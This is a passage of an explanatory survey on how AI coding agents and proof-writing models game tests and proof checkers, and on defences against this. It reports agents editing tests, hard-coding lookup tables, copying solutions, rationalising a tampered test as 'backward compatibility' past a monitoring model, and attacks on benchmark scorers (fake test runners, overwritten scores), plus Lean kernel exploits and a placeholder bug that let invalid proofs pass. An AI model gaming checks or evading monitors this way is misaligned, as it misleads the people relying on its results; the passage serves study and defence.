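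Removing the answers makes searching for them less useful. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that the Qwen developers deleted later changes from their training tasks and turned off the network where a task did not need it. Their agent still searched the history in 21% of attempts and passed 56.6% of those, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. It looked for a copy of the solution in 4.3% of attempts and passed 72.3% of those. These are correlations, and agents may look for help more often on some kinds of task than on others.

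Some searches are hard to classify even with a full record of what the agent did. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program. It found a well-known small renderer on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. Engineers do the same, and a rule against this would forbid a skill that employers want.

### What held-out tests add

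Held-out tests can catch special-casing. A fourth sorting test on [2, 1], which the code's author never saw, would expose the lookup table. Held-out tests don't catch answer retrieval, because a copied fix passes them too. They also miss some tampering. For example, an object that counts as equal to anything will pass hidden comparisons too.

Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little once a language model had read the code, even for detecting special-casing. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were cheats, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so held-out tests weren't needed to show that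 they were wrong.

The held-out tests were a random sample of the original suite, so they shared its weaknesses. If the answer is 0 for nearly all the large inputs in a suite, it is also 0 for nearly all of those in a random third of it. This is partly why these tests exposed far less than Zhao and colleagues' held-out tests, which combined features that the visible tests had covered only separately.

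The comparison also favours the model that read the code, because the aim was to detect cheating and a held-out test can show only that code fails. Someone who needs working code would want the slow programs rejected even if the agents that wrote them hadn't cheated. The 308 solutions used to compare the detectors also included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, so once the reading model had found nearly all of them, another method could add little.

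Making more of the tests visible can reduce the need for hidden ones, but not reliably. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points. Hiding every test cut successful cheating to almost nothing in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

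### Protecting the tests and the scorer

Making tests read-only stops an agent from editing the tests it must pass. Zhong and colleagues found this a good compromise, because agents could still use the tests to check their work. It was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It does not prevent special-casing, because an agent can still read the test inputs and expected outputs and copy them into a lookup table.

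A more thorough measure is to score the solution with a fresh copy of the tests on a machine the agent never controlled, so that any edits the agent made to its own copy have no effect. However, the scorer still has to run the agent's code, and that code can attack the scorer. The two therefore need to run as separate programs with different permissions. For instance, if the sorting function has to output its answer as plain text, the scorer can do the comparison itself, and the agent can no longer pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

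Changing the test values counters special-casing even when the original tests are public. If the scorer replaces [3, 1, 2] with [5, 2, 4], the lookup table has no match and the code returns the list unsorted. The tester needs a trustworthy source of answers for the new values. Any established sorting function can provide them for a sorting task, but they are much harder to get for a program that nobody has written before. Changing the values also doesn't catch a copied solution, because it handles the new numbers correctly.

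### A model that reads the code

A language model can detect a lookup table by reading the solution, without running it. Gabor and colleagues used GPT-5 most often, giving it the problem statement and the final code. On problems with accurate tests, it missed none of the known cheats and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. People checked only the solutions that some detector had flagged and a sample of the rest, so the count may omit cheats that every method missed.

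GPT-5 did worse when the tests themselves were wrong. One set of tests required an answer that the problem statement forbade, and an agent added a special rule to produce it. Because GPT-5 had not seen the tests, the rule looked like an ordinary mistake. The final code also doesn't show whether an agent edited the test script or copied the solution from the web, so a reader needs a record of what the agent did to detect either.

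Models that review a transcript of an attempt can still miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave models transcripts of attempts that had passed impossible tests. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop using outdated option names in a database tool, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent followed the test and justified its choice as "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted the explanation. Gabor and colleagues may have had much more success because contest solutions are short and have one clear purpose.

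### A benchmark hardened against cheating

*MULTI-STEP SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses most of these defences together. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code, such as updating a program that runs the Lua language from version 5.1 to 5.5. After each step, the scorer copies the agent's work into a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. It rebuilds the program from source code, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a finished program behind. It then runs the program from an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero.

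The tests also guard against special-casing. Most graded cases are hidden, and where an official test suite is public, the scorer adds altered versions of its tests. For example, it changes account balances and other values in the tests for a program that processes Ethereum transactions. Some Lua tests must end in an error, so a program that ignores every error can't pass them by running to the end.

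While building the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own scorers. They added a check after each successful attack and ran it against both the attack and their reference solutions, which guards against rejecting honest work. Several of the attacks had beaten the early versions completely:

| What the attack did | Result before the repair | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| A process left running in the background overwrote the score | Step passed | The score travels through a channel that the agent cannot write to |
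| A fake test runner reported every test as passed | Step passed | The scorer loads its own test runner first |
| The submitted program read the expected outputs from the disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | The program's account has no access to those files |
| An official version of the program, hidden in a compressed file, did the work | Step passed | The scorer searches everything the agent can write, including compressed files |
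| A store of earlier results answered repeated inputs during a speed test | 194-fold speedup, against 38-fold for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

Only the speed-test attack used stored answers like those in the sorting table. Better test inputs would not have stopped the fake test runner or the overwritten score, because neither attack depended on the inputs. This kind of hardening also protects only against attacks somebody thought to try, and the researchers accept that some scorers may still miss faults or reject good work.

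Of the 69 tasks, 56 block all network access except to the model itself, so that agents can't look up the answer. The other 13, which move old projects to newer software, keep public access. All the tasks come from public projects, so a model may also remember solutions from its training, and blocking the network can't prevent that. For one library, the scorer measured what share of the lines an agent added appeared word for word in the original code. The median was 9% and the maximum 21%, and some of those matches were probably coincidence. This suggests that the agents wrote most of that code themselves, but a count of identical lines would miss a remembered solution with its variables renamed.

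## What a proof checker guarantees and how false proofs have got through

Tests check a sorting function one list at a time, while a proof can cover every list, and a program can check the proof. Lean, the programming language Amrollahi and colleagues used in their experiment, is also a proof assistant, a system for writing formal proofs and checking them by computer.

### From source text to verdict

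Suppose someone has written the sorting function in Lean and named it `sort`. The next step is to state a theorem about it:

```
theorem sort_correct (l : List Int) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort l) ∧ List.Perm (sort l) l
```

In words, for every list l of whole numbers, no item of `sort l` is larger than any item after it, and `sort l` has the same items as l, each occurring as many times as it does in l.

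The proof comes next. Authors rarely write out every logical step. They mostly write tactics, which are programs inside the proof assistant that build pieces of a proof. One tactic might split a claim about lists into a case for the empty list and a case for longer lists, and another might settle a piece of arithmetic. Lean's elaborator, which translates source text into a simpler core language, runs the tactics to produce a proof term, the complete argument in that core language. The kernel, a small program that alone accepts or rejects proofs, then checks the term against the statement. If the term passes, Lean records the theorem and later proofs can use it.

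The kernel works much like a compiler's type checker, which stops a program from using text where it needs a number. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every list is a function that takes any list and returns a proof for that list. The kernel checks that such a function always returns a proof of the right statement, without running it on any list.

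Tactics are ordinary Lean programs, so anyone can add new ones, according to Lean's reference manual. A faulty tactic normally does little harm, because the kernel still has to accept any proof it builds. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) list a fix for integer arithmetic tactics that sometimes built proofs the kernel rejected. This bug left users without a proof, but it did not let a false theorem through.

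A verifier's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for its "accept" verdict to be reliable. Lean's trusted base includes the kernel and the software and hardware that run it, but by design excludes tactics and any language model that writes proofs.

### One proof for every list

When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, which are statements the logic assumes without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an item from any collection that is not empty. The third allows a definition to group related objects and treat them as the same.

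A short argument shows how a finite proof can cover infinitely many lists. Suppose `sort` works by insertion. It returns the empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the number before the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof has three parts:

- Inserting a number this way into an ordered list gives an ordered list with that number added and nothing else changed.
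- The empty list is already in order, so `sort` is correct for lists of length 0.
- If `sort` is correct for all lists of n numbers, it is correct for all lists of n + 1, because it sorts n of them correctly and then inserts the other one.

Correctness for length 0 therefore implies correctness for length 1, then length 2, and so on for every length. The function that goes through a list only once has no such proof because [3, 2, 1] is a counterexample.

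In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) describe a similar pattern for programs that run step by step. The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out a failure. Each of these three claims concerns a single state or step, so proving it from the code doesn't require following a complete run.

Such proofs are also possible for more practical software. Lean's presentation slides (2026) include a theorem about zlib, a widely used data compression format. The theorem states that compressing any data within a set size limit and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level.

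The axioms must not contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Kang and Kim's argument shows that this condition is also enough to guarantee that a proved theorem like `sort_correct` is true. Suppose the logic proved that `sort` sorts every list correctly, but `sort` actually failed on one. Running `sort` on that list is a finite calculation, and the logic can prove the result of any finite calculation. It would then prove both that `sort` never fails and that it fails on this list, so the axioms would contradict each other.

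Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some assumption always remains. Every proof in Lean relies on the same assumption, and logicians have studied such assumptions for a century. But extending test results to untested inputs requires a new assumption for every program.

The theorem covers only what it states. `sort_correct` does not mention running time, so it would also hold for a function that tried every ordering until it found the sorted one. The kernel also cannot check that a statement expresses what its author meant.

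### Why a failed search proves nothing

Kang and Kim explain the difference between testing and proving by the logical form of the claims. Let R(a, w) be any check that a program can always complete. Two kinds of claim can be built on it:

$$\forall w\; R(a, w) \qquad\qquad \exists w\; R(a, w)$$

The claim on the left, which logicians call a Π₁ claim, says that every w passes the check. If a is a sorting function that always finishes and w is a list, it says that a sorts every list. One failure refutes it, but no number of passed tests establishes it. The claim on the right, which logicians call a Σ₁ claim, says that at least one w passes. If a is a theorem and w is a possible proof, it says that a has a proof. A single proof that passes the check establishes it.

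Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. Suppose a language model proposes proofs of a statement, the kernel checks each one, and the model gives up after a set number of attempts. If the kernel is sound, every proof the system reports is correct. But Kang and Kim prove that the system will give up on infinitely many statements that have proofs, however good the model is.

They argue that the system must give up on infinitely many provable statements. If it gave up on only finitely many, someone could store those in a table, answer "provable" for each of them, and use the system for everything else. The combination would correctly decide whether any statement has a proof. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for a logic with enough arithmetic.

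The result does not establish how often a good model wrongly gives up on statements people care about, but Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment left many functions undecided, which suggests that this can happen often.

The kernel examines only the finished proof term, so the result is the same whether the model understood the problem, tried a million variations or copied the proof from someone else's project. An unreliable model can therefore produce reliable theorems, but a pass does not rule out that it found the proof by unwanted means.

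### Check marks and silent failures

A Lean user can check a proof in several ways, some much stricter than others. Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends choosing a method based on whether the proof's author is honest, meaning they may make mistakes but are trying to write a valid proof, or malicious, meaning they are trying to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. The guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the model's developers intended.

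According to the guide, the editor's blue double check marks are enough for everyday work. They appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, so they catch an unfinished proof or a bug in a tactic. However, they can miss a gap in another result that the proof relies on. People writing proofs often fill such gaps temporarily with the placeholder `sorry`. If the claim about inserting a number has only `sorry` in place of a proof, `sort_correct` can still rely on it and get its check marks.

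Automated tests of AI provers usually run Lean without an editor. According to the guide, building a file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the editor's check marks. In older versions of Lean, a bug made this untrue.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presented two models that write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. During reinforcement learning, Lean's verdict on each proof served as the reward. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition, the large model solved 49, and the small one solved 13 that the large one had not. The small model often used functions for cardinal numbers, which describe the sizes of sets, and the large model did not use them. The paper reported this as an unexpected skill that reinforcement learning had brought out.

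Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, identified at least three invalid solutions, two to PutnamBench problems and one to a problem from another benchmark, miniF2F. They contained `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for useful results while someone is writing a proof. In a finished proof, it counts as a placeholder, and Lean should warn about it. In these solutions, a second error, which involved the cardinal-number functions, made Lean stop before it sent the theorem to the kernel. Because of the bug, Lean reported neither the error nor the placeholder, and the evaluation counted the lack of reported errors as a pass.

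*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit `apply?` during training, which would explain its advantage on problems involving cardinal numbers. This is plausible, but the known cases do not show how many of the 13 extra solutions were invalid or how the model learned to write invalid ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude more broadly that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, but three invalid proofs are too few to support so general a claim.

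Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports that a second version of the DeepSeek paper discusses the bug and gives results with it corrected. *LeanTree* blocks the tactic by default.

### What a list of axioms reveals

A stricter check is to have Lean print every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems its proof relies on. Lean converts each placeholder into a special axiom, so the gap in the proof about insertion would appear in the list for `sort_correct`.

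The list also shows any axioms the author has added. Someone could declare as an axiom that `sort` handles every list correctly and then cite that axiom as the proof. The kernel would correctly accept this, because the theorem follows from the axiom. A reader who sees anything on the list besides the three standard axioms should find out what it assumes.

Some proofs rely on calculations that would take the kernel a long time. Lean can compile such a calculation into machine code, run it, and let the kernel accept the result through an extra axiom. The trusted base then also includes the compiler and every library function for which a programmer has supplied a faster compiled version, because that version might behave differently from the logical definition.

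In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used such a difference to produce a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's real proof is long and difficult. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault in a function that extracts part of a string of text. For an extreme input, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and from that contradiction it could prove Fermat's theorem.

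The editor showed check marks beside the fake proof, but the list of axioms included the extra one for compiled evaluation. The kernel had no fault. Engineers at Trail of Bits had found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself five days after the report.

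The same kind of fault could affect the sorting function. `sort_correct` is a theorem about the logical definition of `sort`, but a user runs the compiled version. If the two differ, the theorem can be true while the program returns the wrong list. Kang and Kim argue more generally that a security proof about a model of a system protects the real system only if the real system can do nothing that the model cannot.

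According to Lean's guide, compiled evaluation is generally trustworthy inside vetted tactics written by honest authors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding or carefully restricting it in automated evaluations.

### Guarding against a malicious proof

The code in a submitted file can do almost anything while Lean builds the file, so a dishonest author has other ways to get a false theorem accepted. The code might add the theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, and the theorem could then have check marks and a clean list of axioms.

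A tool called lean4checker catches this. After Lean has built the project, the tool runs the stored theorems and proofs through the kernel again, which rejects the false theorem. The tool also catches some accidental bugs, such as a mistake in how Lean keeps track of proofs it checks in parallel.

But lean4checker assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, and a determined attacker could corrupt them. It also can't undo damage that the code did to the computer during the build, and it doesn't detect whether the submission has changed what the theorem's terms mean. For example, a submission might redefine "≤" so that it holds between any two numbers, which would make every list count as ordered.

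Comparator, the strictest tool in Lean's guide, is designed to defend against these attacks. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem statement in a separate file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as data. It checks the data's format and runs the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere. It then compares the proved statement with the challenge, so a statement that uses the altered "≤" would not match. Lean's documentation also describes a list of permitted axioms, and its example allows only the three standard ones.

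Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator does not deal with the `apply?` bug. That seems doubtful, at least for this version, because the theorem never reached Lean's records, so comparator should find nothing in the submission to match against the challenge.

Comparator can still accept a false proof if its own code, its sandbox or the kernel has a bug, or if Lean's logic is inconsistent. The challenge file may also state the wrong theorem. Lean's guide says this level of checking should be needed only in high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes.

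### Faults inside the kernel

Kernels have bugs too. Researchers usually demonstrate a serious one by constructing a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can accept a proof of any theorem.

In March 2026, a search using the model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. Finding none did not show that Lean's kernel was sound, and by July people working with AI models had begun to find faults in it.

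Patrick Hulin found one fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), dated 22 July, an attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Anyone able to do that already had simpler ways to get a false theorem accepted. The fault did not affect Comparator, because it keeps submitted code away from the kernel.

The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it. Kumar's disproof, produced with AI assistance, was false but contained no placeholders.

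Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) describe a gap in how the kernel handled certain data types defined in terms of other data types. The kernel did not check some of the information supplied with such a definition, so a malicious program could submit a nonsensical definition and use it to derive a false theorem. Lean's elaborator would catch the error in ordinary source code, but a program could bypass the elaborator by sending the definition directly to the kernel. The resulting proof could also get past comparator.

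The "disproof" had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. According to the release notes, nanoda did not have the same bug. Kumar's proof used a separate nanoda bug, which someone else had already reported and nanoda's developer had only recently fixed. Some accounts are unclear about this. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says that nanoda somehow also failed to detect the error, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that two independent programs had made the same mistake.

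According to extracts from Lean's official postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to check a name elsewhere. The proof used the place that the kernel skipped to hold an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that his AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

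Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list further repairs, including one for another fault that could get past comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's developers released the fixes in version 4.33.1 on 21 August and included them in version 4.34.0 on 14 September. All three exploits needed a specially constructed input, so they mattered to people who check untrusted proofs rather than to authors who check only their own.

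One fault was in how the kernel decided whether two expressions were equal, which it often has to do while checking a proof. It saved its positive answers to avoid repeating work, and if it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal too. That conclusion was correct, but the kernel's direct test could fail to recognise the same equality, so its answer depended on what it had compared before. A crafted input exploited this to make the kernel build a rule that conflicted with its own type, which allowed False to be proved. The kernel now saves answers only for the pairs it has compared.

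In another fault, Lean's kernel treated an object as data when it could not determine whether the object was a proof. This was unsafe because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so the kernel has to prevent anyone from extracting different data from different proofs. Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 (2026) report that nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The repaired kernel rejects the object.

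The remaining fault was in the runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object, so it can free the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count could exceed the counter's limit and start again from zero, much like the overflow in Java's binary search. The kernel could then read memory that the runtime had already freed. An attacker needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory to turn this into a proof of False. The runtime now stops counting once an object reaches the limit.

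The same update replaced old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in them could also cause false results in rare cases. A small kernel is easier to inspect than a large one, but inspecting every line of it would not have revealed faults in GMP or the runtime.

### Whether several kernels are enough

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that independent kernels converge on correctness. In the process Lean's slides describe, anyone can write a kernel and submit it to a public site that compares implementations. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them must be wrong, and developers can investigate. After each repair, the kernels should disagree less often. To fool all of them, an attacker needs a proof that exploits a fault in each.

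The Collatz case supports this argument, since the attack needed two separate bugs and an updated nanoda would have stopped it. But kernels are not always independent. Besides nanoda, Lean users can turn to lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. Its code for defining data types was adapted from the official kernel, and it had the Collatz bug too. The main faults in the official kernel compare as follows:

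| Fault in the official kernel | How other kernels fared |
|---|---|
| Missing check on data types (Collatz) | The updated nanoda rejects the proof; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda caught both of the known attacks |
| Proofs mistaken for data | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug |
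| Overflowing memory counter | nanoda was unaffected, as were other kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

Adding nanoda to the official kernel would have stopped three of these four attacks. Adding only lean4lean would have missed the Collatz attack. With current versions of all three kernels, at least one would probably have rejected each false proof. But comparing kernels can't reveal a fault they all share, because they would agree on the wrong answer. Comparator's example configuration has nanoda switched off, so users have to turn it on.

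In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software, publicly bet $256 on whether a false proof would get past both proof-checking software and experts. One of them wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and appears to settle an important question, and experts then need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined the proof. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement being proved.

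The bettor who expects this to happen has used and studied formal methods for about eight years. He points out that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He suspects that a model cheating in training may have discovered some of the faults OpenAI reported, though he has no evidence. People also find deliberately obscure code hard to read. He accepts that reviewers easily saw through the Collatz "disproof", but he expects later models to hide their tricks better.

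His opponent, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would notice quickly. A program that interferes with Lean has to use distinctive functions, which reviewers can often find with a text search. If a proof exploits a kernel bug and passes comparator, reviewers can safely examine the exported data, which contains no code that could attack them. False proofs also tend to fail when examined in a new way. In the Collatz case, writing the faulty data type back out as ordinary source text makes Lean report an error. He worries most about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, because models can write 100 million lines of code.

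The first bettor could win because of a subtly wrong statement, even if no kernel had failed. His opponent also wins if nobody posts such a proof within the year, so that win alone would not show that experts catch false proofs quickly. Most machine-checked proofs never get expert attention. In training, a model receives its reward as soon as the checker accepts a proof, so a trick that an expert could expose in an hour can be rewarded thousands of times before anyone looks.

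## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a faultless kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a model has to write that statement, and it may differ in meaning from the informal claim it is meant to express. Such a statement is called a misformalization, and a correct proof of it certifies something other than the intended claim.

### Specifying a sorting function

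Suppose a programmer states only that the output of `sort` is in order:

```
theorem sort_ordered (l : List Int) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort l)
```

A function that returns the empty list for every input satisfies this theorem, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof takes one line and needs no extra axioms.

The longer theorem, `sort_correct`, excludes this function by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Each version of the specification still lets some poor function through:

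| What the theorem requires | A poor function that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return the empty list every time |
| The output is a rearrangement of the input | Return the input unchanged |
| Both | Try every ordering until one is in order |

For whole numbers, the two requirements together allow exactly one output for each list. They do not limit running time, so the function that tries every ordering still passes, even though ten numbers have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings.

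The programmer can't exclude the slow function by adding a condition on `sort` itself, because Lean's logic treats two functions as equal if they return the same output for every input. Anything proved about a fast sorting function therefore also holds for the slow one. To prove something about speed, the programmer has to write a version of the function that counts its comparisons, and then prove a limit on the count.

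`sort_correct` also covers less than the original task. The task asked for a function that sorts any list of numbers, but the theorem covers only whole numbers. It would be false for the decimals that computers normally use, because their standard format includes a value called "not a number", and every "≤" comparison with that value is false. No arrangement of a list containing that value and 1 would count as ordered. The programmer would have to forbid the value or decide where it goes, which the person who set the task may never have considered.

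### Four ways to misstate a problem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many misformalizations in benchmarks for AI provers. Some leave out a hypothesis, which can make a theorem false. A competition problem in the benchmark CombiBench asks for a proof that the midpoints between pairs of 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version did not require the original points to be distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the theorem was false and could not be proved. A later version added the condition.

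Other formalizations drop part of the question. In a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality, so a model can pass without working out that equality occurs only when the triangle is equilateral.

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, nothing satisfies them and the theorem is vacuously true. One CombiBench problem concerns an infinite string of letters that repeats every N letters, where N is the shortest such length. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that the string not repeat at any length below N. That includes length 0, and shifting a string by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no string meets the requirement. A model could therefore prove the theorem from the contradiction, without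 reasoning about strings.

Hypotheses can also limit a theorem to trivial cases without contradicting each other. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a theorem about a running total of random steps, from a project on statistical learning. Each step had to have an expected value of 0, given everything known beforehand. The first version also required each step's value to be known beforehand. A value known beforehand equals its expected value, so every step had to be 0 and the theorem covered only totals that never change. The project's developers noticed the mistake and fixed it.

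Number conventions cause faults that are harder to see. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so subtraction on the natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true answer is negative. In that system, 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares two sets of numbers:

- The first contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, which gives 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.
- The second contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b, which gives the same numbers and also 1.

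The first set is therefore strictly inside the second, and the problem is to prove this. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3. The second set then no longer contains 1 or 2 and is strictly inside the first, which is the reverse of the correct answer.

Dropping a question from a problem makes its formal statement weaker and easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write this of omissions in general, but a theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more, so it is usually harder to prove and may be false, though sometimes it is still true. Their main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about vector spaces whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the theorem holds without it, because Lean's axiom of choice guarantees that the subspace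 the exercise asks for exists. Telling whether such a difference is harmful can take mathematical work.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faults on a larger scale by running automatic checkers on 13 variants of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings. They count 398 of these as mechanically certified faults, although one passage in the paper gives 399.

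These numbers are not an error rate. The variants overlap, so one faulty problem can count several times, and a single problem can set off more than one checker. Most findings are only warnings. In 1,518 cases, for example, the checker flagged a division because it could not prove that the divisor was never zero. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, another of the five benchmarks, it dismissed about a third of them.

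Half of the certified faults, 199, are axioms in ProverBench's files rather than misformalizations (statements with the wrong meaning). Another 79 are counterexamples, specific values for which a supposed theorem is false.

Correcting faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers repaired 20 unprovable problem statements by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the repaired versions, respectively. The unprovable versions had caused false rejects, since a model able to prove the intended theorem could not pass.

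When ProofNet#, a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet, strengthened weak statements, the provers that the researchers tested passed less often, so some of the earlier passes had been false accepts. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel out in the overall score, so a plausible score is no evidence that the statements are sound translations.

### Theorems about programs

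Competition problems come with a precise question in words, but for most software, nobody has written down everything the program should do. An agent must therefore decide what to prove before it can prove a program correct.

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* tests this on 884 tasks. An agent receives a Python program and must write a Lean version with tests and theorems. A language model then estimates what share of the human-approved reference theorems the agent's theorems cover. Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, wrote files that compiled every time, but their estimated coverage was only about 10%. The highest estimate was 15.6%, for a Gemini model whose files compiled in about a fifth of the tasks.

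The coverage estimates are rough. When a different model applied the scoring guidelines, its scores correlated moderately with human scores (about 0.61). An agent with low coverage may still have proved true and useful theorems that the reference set omits, and newer models may do better. But the difference between compiling every time and covering a tenth of the reference theorems is too large for scoring noise to explain.

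The agents' theorems can miss the purpose of a task. In one security task, a function copies data into a destination of fixed size and should refuse if the data won't fit. The key theorem is that whenever the copy succeeds, the data was short enough. A function that never refuses violates this theorem but, according to Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, passes all the unit tests. An agent that proves only that a successful copy returns the right data hasn't shown that the function refuses data that won't fit.

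Reviewers of the reference theorems often sent back drafts whose theorems were vacuous in a slightly different sense from the one above. These theorems hold for any program, correct or not. For sorting, an example would be the theorem that the output contains at least zero numbers.

Even a well-chosen theorem in this benchmark is about the Lean version of the program, and it applies to the Python original only if the two behave alike. A developer can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, but this tests whether they match without proving it.

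Writing the program in Lean from the start avoids the translation but leaves a gap between the theorem and the running program. For example, the theorem about zlib compression in Lean's slides would also hold for a pair of functions that both leave the data unchanged, so the theorem alone does not show that files get smaller. It also does not cover what happens when someone decompresses a corrupted or malicious file that the compressor never produced.

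The theorem also leaves out memory. A compiled Lean program depends on the same runtime as Lean's kernel, so in principle the overflowing memory counter could have affected such a program even if every function in it had a correctness proof. The bug was fixed in the runtime, and no theorem about compression would have revealed it.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Misformalization matters more when few people have read the mathematics in any form. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization.

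The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with statements and hypotheses among the reasons for the revisions, along with faults in proofs and citations. OpenAI had warned that results without a formalization could contain errors, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is also most worried about those results. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

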